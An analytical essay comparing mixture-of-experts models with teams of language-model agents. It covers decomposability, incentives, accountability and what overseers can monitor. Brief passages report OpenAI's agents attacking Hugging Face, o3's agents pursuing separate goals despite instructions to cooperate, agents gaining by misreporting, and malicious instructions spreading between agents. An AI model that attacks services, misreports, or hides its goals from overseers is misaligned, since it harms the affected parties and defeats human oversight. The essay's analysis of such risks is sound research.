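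A gradual change can also have an abrupt effect. In the game about sharing information, for example, a small shift in payoffs changed which action was best.

Whether agents share a base model is partly a difference of kind and partly one of degree. One agent can exactly reproduce a team of copies of the same model if every copy reads the whole history, but not once a different model takes a turn. The size of the mismatch then depends on how much the models differ. Suppose the new model is a lightly retrained copy whose probability for each token differs from the original's by a factor of at most 1.001. A transcript's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the two models' probabilities for a 300-token transcript differ by a factor of at most 1.001³⁰⁰ ≈ 1.35.

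### Changes in any order

Engineers don't have to make the six changes in the order listed. If each is a yes-or-no choice, there are 64 combinations, though a few make little sense. Anthropic's employee market gave the agents different payoffs without moving them to different companies. FlexOlmo's developers trained experts separately, but the experts still exchange activations inside one model.

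*NeuroMAS* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the opposite design choices to FlexOlmo. It arranges language-model agents in layers, like the units of a neural network. Each agent reads the question and the messages from the previous layer, then writes a separate message to every agent in the next layer. A final agent writes the answer. The agents have access to their position in the network but have no assigned roles such as "planner" or "critic".

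The agents share one frozen base model, and each has its own small set of trainable parameters. Every agent receives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. As in the Avalon team, no gradient passes between agents. Lu and colleagues call the resemblance to a neural network "architectural rather than algebraic".

Their design includes a setting that ranges from one model to many agents, since a network with no hidden layers is a single model trained by reinforcement learning. They report that large networks can fail when trained from scratch but do better when grown from smaller trained ones.

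NeuroMAS is closer than FlexOlmo to a modular network in how it was trained, but FlexOlmo is closer in what passes between its parts, so the two can't simply be ranked on one scale from modules to agents.

A defender of the single continuum could combine the scales into one score. Suppose each system gets 0 or 1 for its training and for its interface, with 1 for the more agent-like option. FlexOlmo gets 1 for training and 0 for its interface, while NeuroMAS gets 0 and 1, so they tie if the weights are equal. A hospital that may want to withdraw its data would give more weight to training, and an overseer who has to read the messages would give more weight to the interface. The order of the systems therefore depends on what the person ranking them needs.

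### Simon's nearly decomposable systems

The best case for a difference of degree comes from Simon (1962), who asked in *The Architecture of Complexity* when a part of a complex system can be studied on its own. His example is a building that is perfectly insulated from the outside. The walls between its rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles, so heat moves quickly within a room and slowly between rooms.

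A figure in *The Architecture of Complexity* gives invented coupling strengths for cubicles in three rooms. Each is the rate at which heat flows between two cubicles per degree of temperature difference. These are the values for two cubicles in each of two of the rooms.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 100 | 2 | 0 |
| A2 | 100 | – | 1 | 1 |
| B1 | 2 | 1 | – | 100 |
| B2 | 0 | 1 | 100 | – |

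Suppose all the cubicles are the same size. For each degree that A1 is warmer than A2, A1 cools at a rate of 100 and A2 warms at the same rate, so the gap closes at a rate of 200. The links between the rooms add up to 4. Each room has two cubicles to heat or cool, so for each degree of difference between the rooms, each room's average temperature changes at a rate of 2 and the gap closes at a rate of 4. Differences within a room therefore disappear about fifty times as fast as differences between rooms.

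Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, each part depends on the others only "in an aggregate way", so one thermometer per room is eventually enough to track temperatures across the building.

The number of parts depends on the threshold the observer chooses for a weak link. If links of up to 5 count as weak, the table describes two rooms. If only links below 1.5 count, the link of 2 between A1 and B1 joins everything into one system. If links of up to 150 count, there are four separate cubicles. Simon accepted that in most natural systems it is "somewhat arbitrary" where the division into parts stops. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) describes a similar view, in which systems lie on a continuum from "aggregate" (fully decomposable) to "integrated" (not decomposable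 at all).

#### Applying it to AI systems

In Beckmann and Butlin's example, a model draws on roughly eight million numbers to predict one token. At 16 bits each, these take up about 131 million bits, while a 100-token message between two agents can hold at most about 1,660 bits. By this measure, far more information flows within each agent than between agents.

Simon's short-run property also separates agents from experts. Agent B can spend two minutes reading filings regardless of what agent C is doing. An expert can't work ahead, because the rest of the network has to wait for it.

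Agents can be more or less insulated from one another. A 1,000-token document holds at most about 16,600 bits as text, but an agent that instead sends the cache a model like Mistral-7B computes for that document transfers about a billion bits. A chart of how much each agent sends to every other, much like Simon's table, would show the tightly coupled core that the patchwork hypothesis expects in some groups.

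In Simon's building, the temperature differences between cubicles average out, so only a room's overall temperature matters to its neighbours. Messages between agents don't average out in this way, because one sentence can completely change what the receiving agent does. If a malicious instruction gets through, the average content of the other messages hardly matters. A team of agents may therefore meet Simon's short-run condition, that each part behaves almost independently, without meeting his long-run condition, that the parts affect each other only in aggregate.

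The amount of communication between parts is also a poor measure of how much they depend on each other. In the coin game, a single bit raised the team's average score from 0 to 1. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* describes nearly decomposable systems as ones in which the interactions between components contribute little to what the components can do. In a collective system these interactions contribute a great deal, so a team that is nearly decomposable when judged by how much its members communicate can still be tightly integrated in its abilities.

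The table also has no place for ownership. If rooms A and B had different landlords, every number in it would be the same.

#### Measuring what the parts know together

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) applies a different measure, information decomposition, to the inside of language models and to teams of agents. It separates the information two parts give about a result into redundancy, which either part gives alone, and synergy, which only the two give together. In the coin game, neither coin alone gives any information about whether the two match, but together they determine the answer, so there is one bit of synergy. If two agents report the same coin, their information about that coin is fully redundant.

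Information decomposition could provide a common scale for modules and agents, and unlike a count of messages, it depends on what the parts contribute. The result still depends on what researchers record. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* describes an analysis of language models in which researchers treated attention heads and mixture-of-experts modules as parts and recorded only the size of each part's output at each token. A similar score for a team would have to use other data, such as the agents' answers, so equal scores would not mean that a model and a team are equally integrated.

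### Is a mixture of experts a kind of agent system?

Liao and colleagues argue that agent systems will outperform single models. They regard a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends an input to a specialist, as the simplest case of their theory. They name three ways agent systems go further, but each of these claims is only partly correct.

The first proposed difference is scope. Experts work within one forward pass, while agents have "independent parameters" and reason over several steps. Reasoning over several steps is a real difference, but agents don't need independent parameters, because many teams, such as Avalon's, consist of copies of one model.

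One argument about topology (the layout of connections) is that a mixture-of-experts model routes in a single layer, while agents can form any network without loops. This describes one layer of the model but not the whole model. For every token, Qwen3-30B-A3B picks 8 of 128 experts in each of 48 layers, with about 1.4 trillion possible choices per layer. Older designs also went beyond one layer. *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026), a survey, describes hierarchical mixtures that send an input to a leaf of a tree.

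A network still differs from a team of agents in that its layers always run in the same order, while agents can decide during a task whom to consult. But Liao and colleagues complain that most current agent frameworks are fixed pipelines that people designed in advance. If so, most existing teams don't differ from a network in this way.

They also contrast a mixture of experts, which has a trained, differentiable router, with agents, which can use tools, look up new information and revise their work. Tools and new information do set agents apart, but the way a system was trained does not, since Lu and colleagues trained a whole team of agents against one final reward.

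#### A definition that fits too much

Liao and colleagues define an agent system formally by three components:

- a graph without loops, whose nodes are the agents;
- a learnable function at each node, with its own parameters;
- a rule that combines the outputs of earlier nodes into the input of a later one.

An ordinary neural network fits this definition. Each layer can be a node, the layer's weights are the node's parameters, and adding a layer's output to the stream is the combining rule. The small network that computes |x| also fits, with its two hidden units and its output unit as three "agents".

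The mathematics that follows even suits an ordinary network better than a network of agents. To measure how an error spreads, Liao and colleagues multiply the derivatives of one agent's output with respect to another's along every path to the result. Training an ordinary network calculates the same kind of product, but when agents exchange text drawn token by token, there is no such derivative. The ban on loops is also awkward for agents, because one agent often asks another a question, reads the reply and asks again. To fit this into the graph, each turn would have to be a separate node, so one agent would appear as several.

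This weakens their main theorem, that the error of a well-designed agent system shrinks much faster than that of a single model. If a single layered network also counts as an agent system, the definition cannot explain the advantage. The advantage comes from their assumptions about how tasks divide, as in their argument about routing.

#### Contrasts in the literature

He, Treude and Lo (2024) reviewed 71 studies in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering* and found a simpler contrast. In their account, experts do not interact, whereas agents exchange messages and improve their work in response to feedback.

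Two experts in the same layer do not communicate with each other, but an expert in an earlier layer can pass information to one in a later layer through the residual stream. In a standard transformer, a later layer can influence an earlier one only through the token the model writes, which the earlier layer reads on the next pass. Even within a single model, then, two-way communication between layers depends on text, written one token at a time.

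He and colleagues also point out that agents can get outside feedback, for example by running their code through a compiler, and that a person can step in while they work. These differences are more convincing, because an expert cannot receive either kind of help between layers.

Hoveyda and colleagues add that experts are usually similar networks that learn their specialities, while designers give agents different abilities and assign their roles. Both contrasts describe common practice but have exceptions. Some teams consist of copies of one agent, and the agents in NeuroMAS learn their roles. Hoveyda and colleagues also want the components' roles to be learned in the search systems they propose.

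#### Agents as a mixture of experts

Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* that a group of agents discussing a question behaves like a mixture of experts, even though nobody trained a router.

They start from a model that sociologists use to describe how people in a group change their opinions. Each agent begins with a belief s, such as the probability that answer A is correct. In every round it mixes this first belief with what the others now think, and its stubbornness γ sets the proportions. For two agents, leaving out a term for how strongly each holds on to its latest view, the beliefs b settle where

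b₁ = γ₁s₁ + (1 − γ₁)b₂

b₂ = γ₂s₂ + (1 − γ₂)b₁

Suppose γ₁ = 0.5 and γ₂ = 0.25. Solving the two equations gives b₁ = 0.8s₁ + 0.2s₂ and b₂ = 0.6s₁ + 0.4s₂, and the average of b₁ and b₂ is 0.7s₁ + 0.3s₂. If agent 1 first gave answer A a probability of 0.9 and agent 2 gave it 0.4, the group's final probability for A is 0.75. The group's result is a weighted average of the agents' first answers, with weights that play the same role as a router's weights on experts.

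Bause and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 Mini on multiple-choice exam questions and found that the agents' weights changed with the question. If the weights had been the same for every question, the group would have been an ordinary ensemble. The most confident agents usually gained the most influence, and often one or a few agents dominated.

They also prove that such a group beats its best member when the gain from specialisation, plus the benefit of averaging different beliefs, exceeds the loss from following the wrong agent. Suppose agent 1 has an average error of 0.2 on half the questions and 0.6 on the rest, and agent 2 has the reverse. Either agent alone averages 0.4, and always following the better one would give 0.2. If the group follows a single agent each time and picks the wrong one for a quarter of the questions, its error is 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.3, which is still better than 0.4.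 If it picks the wrong one for half of them, its error is 0.4, the same as either agent alone.

This inequality would also apply to a trained router that chooses between whole models, so the analogy is informative. But a weighted average of the agents' initial beliefs can never favour an answer to which every agent gave zero probability. A team that finds a new document can reach such an answer, so the model fits discussion better than research. The group also has no router that an operator could inspect or replace, only a pattern in how the agents respond to one another.

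### Eight systems compared

| System | Joint training | Goals | Operators | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | The whole network | One loss | One | Activations |
| FlexOlmo | None, or the router only | One kind of loss on different texts | Several train it, one runs it | Activations |
| Cache-to-Cache | The fuser only | One answer | One in the tests, two possible | KV cache |
| GPT-5 at launch | The router, on user behaviour and correct answers | One answer | One | Text of the conversation |
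| The Avalon team | The whole team | One shared reward | One | Text and files |
| Anthropic's employee market | None as a group | Opposed on price | One | Text |
| OpenAI's agents in the July 2026 attack | None reported as a group | Separate test tasks, partly pursued together | One | Messages and files |
| Cursor's editor with several companies' models | None reported between suppliers | One result for the user, but rival suppliers | Several | Text and code |

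Joint training and shared goals usually go together in these systems, but Cache-to-Cache shows that a shared goal does not require joint training. Of these systems, the employee market is the furthest from a modular network in its goals, and Cursor's editor is the furthest in its operators.

Of the systems in the table, only Cursor's editor clearly had several operators while it ran, and most of what outsiders know about that arrangement comes from company statements and news reports. The controlled experiments each had one operator, so they provide little evidence about how agents behave when no single organisation can see or stop the whole group.

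### What each property decides

#### Whether testing the parts is enough

Parts that trained together may behave differently apart, and the merged models show that separately trained parts can need joint tests too.

Tests of single parts are enough only if they cover everything the parts can send one another. Suppose agent C sends agent D one of four permitted values and D receives nothing else. Testers can measure how often C sends each message m and how often D fails after receiving it. The pair's failure rate is then

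P(failure) = Σ P(m) × P(failure | m)

If C sends "unknown" 10% of the time and D then fails in half the cases, while D fails in 2% of the other cases, D's overall failure rate is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 6.8%. This calculation doesn't require testing C and D together. If D also reads a web page that C has read, the calculation has to include the page, because it could mislead both agents at once.

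Ten such fields allow about a million messages, which software could still test if D took little compute to run. A free-text message of 100 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10⁵⁰⁰ possibilities. Testers can only sample these, and they need to test the agents together to find out which ones occur.

#### Whether incentives matter

The designer can concentrate on clear conventions and enough communication when the parts share a payoff, but must also ensure that no part gains by misreporting when their payoffs are separate.

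In the sharing game with separate payoffs, an agent gained 1 point by withholding information, whatever the other did. If the operator fines withholding by F points with probability q, this incentive disappears when q × F is greater than 1. If audits catch one case in five, the fine has to exceed 5 points.

A fine works only on a part of the system that can respond to it without retraining. An agent may be able to do this, but an expert in a mixture-of-experts layer cannot. Agents told to cooperate may still have separate goals, as o3's agents showed, so an operator has to observe how agents behave when the payoffs change.

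#### Who answers for harm

The number of operators matters more for accountability than the number of agents. OpenAI ran all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so there was one company to hold to account, whether the group counted as one system or as 700.

When several companies operate the agents, responsibility for an error depends on what each company supplied and promised. Suppose a team of agents that assesses loans wrongly rejects an applicant because a search firm's agent returned records about another person with the same name. The applicant can complain to the company that sells the team. That company needs logs to show that the error came from the search firm, and a contract that makes the firm responsible for it. If nobody had assembled the agents into a team, the applicant might have no seller to complain to.

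Ownership alone doesn't determine fault. A company could own every agent in the loan team and still need to know whether the search agent, its instructions or the source it consulted caused the error, so that it can prevent another one.

#### What overseers can monitor

The interface determines what an outsider can check without the developer's help. Engineers can change the interface, for example by replacing text with caches to save time, without changing the companies, the goals or the training.

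A readable interface is useful only if someone reads it in time. One person spending 30 seconds on each of the 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face attack would need about 580 hours. An operator would therefore need software to select what people should read, and would have to test that software too.
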